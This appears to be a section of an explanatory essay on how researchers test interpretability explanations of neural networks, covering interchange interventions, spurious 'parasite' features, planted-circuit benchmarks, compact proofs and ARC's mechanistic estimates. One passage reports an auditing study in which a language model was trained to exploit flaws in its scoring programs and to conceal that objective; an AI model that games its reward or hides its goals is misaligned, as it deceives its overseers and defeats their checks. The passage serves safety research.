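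The transplant reads x from a neuron that doesn't affect the network's output and writes it to a neuron that is normally inactive. Makelov and colleagues found directions that behave like this in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024. According to the summary in *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026), they argued that an intervention isn't wrong merely because it uses directions that later layers ignore, since a real representation may lie partly along them. For example, a network might store x in two neurons while the next layer reads only one. It would be reasonable to say that the network represents x along the direction halfway between the two neurons, even though half of that direction has no further effect.

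That seems right, and the two examples suggest a way to tell such cases apart. In the second network, a transplant from 5 gives (5, 5), the same state the network reaches when the input is 5. In the first, it gives (3, 2, 1), which no input produces. A transplant is suspect if it creates a state unlike any the network normally reaches. Removing the direction is another useful check. If we set the first two neurons of the first network to zero, the output doesn't change.

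### Matching almost any algorithm to any network

For larger networks, researchers use distributed alignment search to find the directions. It trains a rotation of activation space so that interchange interventions on a few of the rotated coordinates match the algorithm as often as possible. A rotation lets a variable lie along any direction, but not along a curve or in a more complicated pattern. Networks may represent some things in these ways, which is a reason to consider more flexible mappings.

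Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this makes the test worthless if the mapping has no restrictions at all. Any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as finite texts can.
- Different inputs give different states at every layer.
- At every layer, some state leads to each possible output.
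- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, for all the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

In the adding network, every input has its own state, so a sufficiently flexible mapping can assign the labels "a + b = 3" and "c = 3" to the state for (1, 2, 3). An interchange intervention changes the first label to "a + b = 9". The mapping then converts the new labels back into a state, which can be any state that makes the network output 12. The prediction comes true even if the network never computed a + b, because the mapping has done the addition.

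The second assumption is plausible for transformers, as Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem about prompts suggests. Because transformers keep all the information about their inputs, which counts against Saba, it is also easier to fit false algorithms to them.

A mapping that exists in theory might be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to find some by training. They used language models from the Pythia family with 31 million to 410 million weights, and a task like the one with Mary and John. The algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible mapping, they reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The theorem assumes that the network gives the right answers, so the experiment suggests that the problem also occurs in models the theorem doesn't cover.

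The obvious remedy is to restrict the mapping, for instance to rotations. As the 410-million-weight model learned the task, the accuracy of rotations rose roughly in step with the model's, while the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect from the start. This makes rotations look more trustworthy, but their accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's, so even a rotation may learn part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues recommend rotations or other linear mappings when there is reason to think the network stores the feature linearly. They give no general rule for other cases, but say researchers may have to weigh a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

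Testing on new material also helps. The flexible mapping did badly when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, which suggests that it had partly memorised the names. Running the same search on null models would also have given reason for doubt.

### A false carry in two-digit addition

Restricting the mapping doesn't completely remove the problem. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on Pythia-1b so that changing the subject of a sentence from a man to a woman would make the next verb plural, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The transplant worked, even though English verbs don't depend on gender and a competent language model shouldn't have this connection.

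The mapping was only slightly more flexible than a rotation. With a rotation, a transplant reads and writes along the same direction, but a mapping that can also stretch and skew two coordinates can read mostly from one direction and write mostly to another. Here it read from a direction that separated men from women and wrote to one that controlled the verb. Unlike the neuron that was always 0, the verb direction can be active in ordinary text, so the altered state may look fairly normal. Sutter and colleagues prove that such false features must exist when the two directions separate the cases clearly enough, and that a rotation can also find them under stricter conditions.

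The hypothesis that verbs depend on gender is implausible, but the same thing happened with a plausible one, that Llama-3.1-8B stores the carry as a separate variable when it adds. Adding 27 and 64 by hand requires carrying a 1, but adding 18 and 11 doesn't. If the model does store the carry separately, transplanting it from the second sum to the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible mapping found one that worked well.

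Three further results suggest that it isn't the carry the model uses:

- Removing the two dimensions involved reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at about 99.1%.
- The direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. For a grammatical feature that the model probably does use, the two could line up.
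- The researchers could use the same information about carrying to change the answer by amounts other than 10, which a real carry wouldn't do.

The small drop in accuracy isn't conclusive by itself, since other components may have compensated, as the backup heads did in GPT-2 small. But together the three results are good evidence against the carry explanation. Its high interchange intervention accuracy had not revealed any of them.

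### Networks with a planted algorithm

When nobody knows how a network works, a method for explaining it can produce a result that looks right but is wrong. Researchers have therefore built networks whose algorithms they know, so that they can check the methods' results against those algorithms.

In 2023, Lindner and colleagues at DeepMind released Tracr, a compiler that converts a short program, such as one that reverses a list, into the weights of a transformer without training. Every component has a known purpose. But the weights look very different from those of a trained model, and most of them are zero, so an explanation method could do well on Tracr networks just because they are so tidy.

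The networks in InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues (2024), are a compromise between compiled and ordinary networks. InterpBench builds on a method from *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021), which trains a network to match a known algorithm's output under interchange interventions. InterpBench adds a penalty if components outside the planned circuit affect the output. The resulting networks follow the known algorithm, but their weights are set by training, so they resemble ordinary networks more closely than compiled ones do.

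A method is easy to score when the circuit is already known. If the circuit has 20 connections and a method returns 25, of which 18 are correct, it has found 90% of the circuit, but 28% of the connections it returned are wrong. Gupta and colleagues found that a method that removes connections one at a time was among the most accurate, while a faster one that estimates each connection's importance from gradients did worse in its basic form. So methods can recover much of a planted circuit, but a plausible result may still contain many errors.

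The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compares methods on larger models as well. One part tests how well methods find circuits, and the other tests how well they find where a model stores a particular variable. Refined gradient-based methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best at finding circuits. For finding variables, distributed alignment search did best, and the features of sparse autoencoders were no better than ordinary neurons.

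However, most models in this benchmark learned their tasks through ordinary training, so nobody knows the true answers. The benchmark scores circuits by how well they preserve behaviour, and variables by interchange interventions based on a proposed algorithm. One proposed variable was the carry in two-digit addition, so a method would have scored well if it found this false carry and badly if it correctly found nothing. A high score on such a task is therefore weaker evidence than recovering a planted circuit.

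### Finding a hidden objective

Researchers can also plant an objective instead of an algorithm. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the hidden objective of exploiting flaws in the programs that scored its answers, the same kind of objective as in the auditing game with natural language autoencoders. The model also exploited flaws that its training hadn't rewarded it for exploiting, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of tricks. The researchers then trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

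Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed.

This is a more realistic test than recovering a compiled program, and the teams' success is encouraging. But the successful teams combined several methods, including sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary conversations with the model, so their success doesn't show that examining activations would have been enough. The AI agent with a natural language autoencoder had no access to the training data, and it usually failed.

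The game also tests something different from what an interchange intervention does, because a team could correctly name the objective without knowing how the model represents it or which components act on it. Naming the objective may be all an auditor needs, but it doesn't confirm an explanation of the model's internal steps.

### From planted mechanisms to learned ones

A method that fails to recover a planted mechanism is hard to trust on an ordinary model, where the task is probably more difficult. Success is weaker evidence, because planted mechanisms differ from learned ones in ways that may make them easier to find.

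A planted algorithm usually consists of steps a person chose and can name. Ordinary training can produce several imperfect versions of an algorithm at once, as it did in some networks that learned modular addition, and it often leaves backup components. InterpBench penalises interference from outside the planned circuit, so its networks have less of this redundancy. It also creates its networks with interchange interventions, which may favour methods that rely on the same kind of intervention. To plant hidden objectives, the researchers wrote documents describing the flaws the model was meant to exploit, so the training data contained the answer in plain English. There might be no such documents for an objective that arose by accident.

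Networks that learned small mathematical tasks are a useful middle case, because nobody designed their mechanisms but researchers can examine them exhaustively. They give some reason for caution about testing by intervention, because the interventions used to test the coset explanation had similar results on a network that the explanation didn't fit.

Researchers could apply the same check more widely by testing an intervention on networks known to work in another way before relying on it to confirm an explanation. These could include semi-synthetic networks trained to give the same outputs by a rival algorithm. If a network built to compute a + (b + c) also passes the test for (a + b) + c, then passing that test is not evidence of the order in which a network that learned by itself adds the numbers.

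## Proof that an explanation accounts for a model's behaviour

A false explanation can pass an interchange intervention, as one based on the carry in two-digit addition did. Some researchers therefore also argue that people who understand how a network works should be able to prove something about its behaviour with less work than running it on every input.

Suppose a program doubles whole numbers, and we want to prove that its output is even for every input up to a million. We could run it a million times, or read the line that multiplies by two. The second proof, which researchers call a compact proof, is much shorter, but it requires knowing how the program works. A proof based on a wrong or incomplete explanation will either save no work or give a very weak guarantee.

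### Finding the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tried this on 151 small transformers trained to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one attention head, no MLP and 8,320 weights. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs.

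The attention head gives larger numbers more attention. Raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the two largest numbers are 31 and 30 and the others are much smaller, 31 therefore gets about 77% of the attention and 30 gets about 23%. The head then copies the numbers to the output in those proportions, so 31 gets the highest score.

The longest proof doesn't use the explanation and just runs the model on every input. A shorter one relies on the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. In the input (5, 17, 40, 9), the 5 and the 17 might each pull the model away from the right answer, 40, but a mixture of the two can't do more harm than the worse one alone. So if the model is right on every input made from 40, the final 9 and copies of at most one other number, such as (5, 5, 40, 9) and (17, 17, 40, 9), it must also be right on (5, 17, 40, 9). Researchers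 then need to check only combinations of three numbers (the largest, the last and one other), of which there are at most 64³, or 262,144.

An even shorter proof uses the fact that the attention a number receives hardly depends on which number comes last. This lets researchers check pairs instead of triples, but they have to consider parts of the model separately and assume the worst case for how those parts combine.

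| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Triples | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Pairs | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Pairs, with a cruder treatment of sums | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The triples proof takes about four million times less arithmetic than checking every input and loses less than five percentage points. The pairs proof takes 16 times less arithmetic than the triples proof but loses another 25 percentage points.

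The last two rows differ in how they handle parts that depend on the same number. Suppose one part of a model adds 3 to the right answer's lead when some number is high and 0 when it is low, while another part does the opposite. The total is always 3. Adding the worst case for each part gives 0 + 0 = 0, as though the number could be low and high at once. Gross and colleagues avoid much of this underestimate by adding the second part's average effect for each value of the shared number to the first part's effect before looking for the worst case. In the example, this gives the correct total of 3.

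They tried 102 proof strategies, and the shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. They counted how many numbers each proof leaves for researchers to fill in by observation. Checking every input leaves about a billion, the triples proof about 16,000, and the shorter proofs between 4,000 and 8,000. Shorter proofs therefore relied on more understanding of the model. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantees tended to be stronger for models whose attention fitted the simple account more closely, although the clearest relationship explained only 41% of the variance.

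The saving grows quickly with the length of the input. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, checking every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020. The triples proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average.

### Proofs for networks that combine shuffles

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare explanations of the networks that combine shuffles of five cards. They wrote a program that takes a network's weights and an explanation and builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. The program then works out how far the real network's scores can differ from the idealised network's.

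In the earlier three-card example, the idealised network gives the right answer a score of 2 and the next best answers 0.5, a lead of 1.5. If the real network's lead is always less than 1.5 below that, the real network must also choose the right answer. The idealised network gives the same set of scores for every pair of shuffles, so running it once is enough to find its lead.

The program never guarantees more than the network's true accuracy, whatever explanation the researchers supply. If the explanation is false, the idealised network will usually be very different from the real one, and the program will guarantee little or no accuracy.

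With the explanation based on ρ-sets, the program guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying all 14,400 pairs. The average guarantee was 50.4%, because the guarantee was close to 100% for many networks and 0% for many others. The average was 91.7% among the 55 networks in which Wu and colleagues found no departure from their explanation.

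The coset explanation gave a guarantee of 0% for every network. In this case the proof was a stricter test than the earlier interventions, which hadn't exposed the gaps in the explanation. But a guarantee of 0% doesn't refute an explanation. The cosets are real, and Wu and colleagues admit they may have made needlessly pessimistic assumptions when turning the explanation into a proof. They regard a weak guarantee as only weak evidence against an explanation, though they consider a strong one strong evidence for it.

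*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends using compact proofs to grade the accuracy and simplicity of any explanation of a network's mechanism, however researchers found it.

### How small errors ruin a guarantee

Every explanation leaves something out, and a proof has to allow for the largest error the missing parts could cause. Suppose an explanation ignores 100 small effects, each of which raises or lowers the right answer's lead over the other answers by 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and together they typically change the lead by around 0.1. In the worst case, they all lower the lead, for a total of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5 before these effects are counted, the model is almost certainly right, but the proof fails because it can't rule out the worst case.

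Gross and colleagues had trouble proving a useful limit on an explanation's error even in their one-layer models. One simple pattern in the attention was about 620 times stronger than the next, so ignoring the rest caused little error. But the attention scores come from multiplying several tables of weights. When the researchers simplified each table separately and assumed that the leftovers combined in the worst way, their limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out.

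The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build a compact proof from a crosscoder, which is like a sparse autoencoder but reconstructs the activations of several layers from one set of features. The attraction is that researchers would no longer have to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. The proof adds up errors layer by layer:

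error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error from this layer

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and every layer adds 0.1, the limit is 0.1 after one layer, 1.5 after four and 102.3 after ten. The method gives useful bounds for a single MLP layer, but the bounds for a full model are too loose to guarantee anything.

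Much of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron, because a ReLU's response to two features together can differ from the sum of its responses to each. In a 33-million-weight model that writes children's stories, the strongest feature at a neuron typically supplied 30% of the neuron's total input from features. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on such overlaps raised that share to 80% and made its reconstructions about 20% worse. The penalty might eventually make proofs easier, but nobody has yet used it to get a meaningful guarantee for a whole language model.

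### Estimates in place of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, funded the work on compact proofs but doesn't expect them to work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard, because it is often very hard to prove that something has no pattern. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but a tenth is still the best guess unless somebody finds a pattern that suggests otherwise.

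ARC wants to treat networks the same way. Researchers would assume that the 100 small effects are unrelated unless someone had found a connection between them, and would estimate their total at around 0.1 instead of 1. Gabriel Wu, then a visitor at ARC, made estimates like this for the models that find the largest number. He roughly followed the triples proof but approximated the errors instead of finding their worst case, and his estimates came much closer to the models' real accuracy than any of the short proofs did.

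ARC now calls these mechanistic estimates, because researchers derive them from a network's weights and structure instead of running the network on a sample of inputs. For example, suppose a single neuron outputs ReLU(z), where z is drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. Calculus gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. If we instead ran the neuron on 100 random inputs and averaged the outputs, we would typically be off by about 0.06.

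Because a mechanistic estimate comes with no guarantee, ARC's *Competing with sampling* proposes judging it against random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If a model is right 95.3% of the time, an estimate based on 1,000 random inputs is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that uses as much computation should be at least as close on average.

Researchers could cheat on this test by writing the model's accuracy into the explanation. ARC therefore requires one explanation to give good answers to many randomly chosen questions about the model. It also limits the explanation's length to roughly the size of the network.

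ARC is mainly interested in rare failures, which sampling is likely to miss. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸, and nobody could run enough samples to measure it. But someone who knew the three conditions could measure the probability of each separately, with about a million samples, and multiply the results.

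ARC's clearest results so far are for networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that follows the approximate distribution of the activations from layer to layer. Across a wide range of computing budgets, it was more accurate than sampling for networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic for the same accuracy. ARC and AIcrowd, which hosts programming contests, have since invited the public to improve on the method. It doesn't yet work for trained networks, because training can create patterns that it would ignore.

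### Counting surprise

ARC also has a stricter measure, surprise accounting, which counts the bits of surprise left in a model's behaviour once we have the explanation. An outcome with probability p has log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so one toss of a fair coin has 1 bit and a certain outcome has none.

ARC's example is a circuit that combines eight true-or-false inputs using AND, OR and NOT gates. It has two halves, which both receive all eight inputs, and a final gate that combines their results. The circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. If each output were a coin toss, getting TRUE every time would amount to 256 bits of surprise. An explanation should reduce this number, but every coincidence the explanation relies on adds to it.

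| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, the NOT gates in the two halves follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so knowing about the final gate reduces the surprise of each output from 1 bit to about 0.415. The pattern of NOT gates helps very little by itself. Combined with the last observation, it shows that the two halves always give opposite outputs, just as "p and q" is true exactly when "not p or not q" is false. For any input, one of the halves is therefore TRUE, so the final OR always outputs TRUE.

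The two columns correspond to a proof's length and the weakness of its guarantee. Both are in bits, so we can add them. The exact numbers depend on what we expect beforehand. For example, ARC counts 1 bit for the OR gate because it treats AND and OR as equally likely.

ARC says researchers fully understand a trained network when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that training used to produce the network. By this standard, a look-up table can be a good enough explanation of memorised facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

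### The smallest networks nobody fully understands

In January 2026, ARC's *AlgZoo* presented a collection of trained models with 8 to 1,408 parameters (weights and any other numbers that training adjusts). ARC believed it more or less fully understood a model with 32 parameters, but it had failed to fully understand the next largest model on which it had spent serious effort, which had 432.

These models are recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They take in one number at a time and update the same few neurons at each step.

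The smallest network ARC describes has two neurons and 10 parameters. It receives two numbers, so it has to find the smaller one. ARC worked out ideal weights for this task. At each step, the first neuron takes the new number, subtracts its own previous value and adds the second neuron's previous value. The second neuron takes the negative of that sum, and both apply a ReLU. Given 3 and then 5, the neurons are at 3 and 0 after the first number. After the second, they are at ReLU(5 − 3 + 0) = 2 and ReLU(−5 + 3 − 0) = 0. The score for the first position is the first neuron minus the second, which is 2, and the score for the second position is the reverse, −2. The network therefore picks the first position, where the 3 was.

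The trained network does nearly the same thing but gets about one in 13,000 sequences wrong. ARC derived that error rate from the weights with a few calculations, while sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. The explanation has about 40 bits of surprise, which ARC thinks plausibly matches the amount of selection in training.

The model with 32 parameters has four neurons, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. There were too many cases to check one by one, so ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number. The resulting estimate roughly matched the one from sampling, though ARC is less sure that this counts as a full understanding. ARC also used the analysis to write a better set of weights by hand, with 99.99% accuracy.

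The model with 432 parameters has 16 neurons, takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC could describe five of its neurons. One roughly holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds that largest number. After 2 and 5, for instance, their values are about 2 and 3, and if the next number is 3, their values become about 5 and 0. The other three help compute the largest number when one particular number is left out. This is useful because the result is the second largest number when the one left out is the largest.

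ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But the hand-built network needs 22 neurons, and ARC hasn't managed to match most of the trained model's neurons to them. Most of the other 11 neurons in the trained model have too many strong connections to separate in the same way. ARC couldn't use what it knew to estimate the model's accuracy well, and would consider an estimate as good as one from sampling a major breakthrough.

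Readers attempted the challenge in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found that the activations of four neurons closely follow a weighted combination of the largest and second-largest numbers so far (R² = 0.992), with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. The reader hadn't examined most of the other neurons.

Another reader described a "phase wheel", in which the network's state rotates over time and the angle indicates a number's position. A smaller adjustment indicates whether the largest number came before or after the second largest. When asked to use this description to estimate the model's accuracy, the reader worked out which neurons are active at each step and reduced the later steps to one linear calculation for each pair of positions.

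This is progress, but it still isn't the estimate ARC asked for. The reader's calculation follows only the two largest numbers. When the other eight are set to zero, the network is always right, so explaining that case can't account for the mistakes it makes on ordinary sequences.

The failure to explain such a small model gives some support to critics who think learned computation is too complex to summarise. But size is a poor guide to how hard a model is to explain, since researchers proved useful guarantees for the models that find the largest of four numbers, which have about 19 times as many weights but a simple mechanism. ARC's standard is also harder to meet than the one applied to compact proofs. A compact proof that guarantees 95.3% accuracy for a model that is right 99.92% of the time counts as a success, even though testing the model on a few hundred random inputs would give a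 much closer estimate of its accuracy.

### What the proofs say about meaning

A compact proof establishes a claim about behaviour, such as that a network is right on at least 95% of inputs, but not that the words people use for the network's internal states are correct. Wu and colleagues' program uses the representation and ρ-set assigned to each neuron. It doesn't use the phrase "card 1 to position 2", so the proof would be the same if someone called the cards guests and the positions chairs.

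Two explanations can also lead to the same proof. In the small XOR network, one reading was that the first neuron detects whether at least one input is 1, and the other was that it holds the answer. On either reading, both neurons depend only on the sum of the inputs, so we can check the sums 0, 1 and 2 instead of all four inputs. The proof is equally short and guarantees 100% accuracy either way. An intervention showed that the second reading was wrong, but the proof can't show this because it covers only what the network does without intervention.

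Méloux and colleagues counted about 107,000 interpretations per network on average in their basic experiment with small logical functions. Using proof length to choose between interpretations is unlikely to reduce that number much, because there are only four possible inputs and checking them all already takes little work.

Mechanistic estimates are even further from a semantic explanation. ARC expects the explanations behind them to be as large as the network, possibly just as unreadable, and to be processed only by an algorithm. It doubts that "interpretability" is the right name for this work. Random networks illustrate the difference, because ARC's method predicts their average output even though they have learned nothing that their states could represent.

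Ordinary verification of neural networks covers only their outputs, but some newer proofs also cover internal states. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves statements about attention heads in pretrained transformers. For example, it can prove that the tokens a head attends to most stay the same for every input within a set distance of the original. This shows that a researcher hasn't described an accident of one input, but it doesn't establish that they have given the head the right name.

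The best defence of compact proofs is that a short proof is very unlikely to give a strong guarantee unless the network has the structure that the proof uses. Checking 14,400 pairs of shuffles in a third of the time is possible only if the weights follow some regularity, and if researchers have described the wrong regularity, the guarantee is normally weaker.

Proofs can also expose an explanation that leaves out part of a mechanism. Take the network in which A and B both copy the input X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. If we claim that only A matters, we have to assume the worst about B. A alone makes the output correct when X is 1, but when X is 0, B might be 1, which would make the output wrong. So we can guarantee only 50% accuracy, whereas we could guarantee 100% with an explanation that includes both paths.

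This reply is convincing for the mathematical part of an explanation. How easily we can interpret the mathematics depends on the task. In the models that find the largest number, the proof relies on attention rising from token 0 to token 63. The task determines that these tokens stand for numbers, so we need little further interpretation to say that the model gives larger numbers more attention.

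This shortcut is not available for language models. To prove that a model's "Texas" features represent Texas, researchers would need a formal definition of what it means for a text to be about Texas. They would also need to define the behaviour they want to guarantee, such as giving honest answers, which nobody has formally defined.
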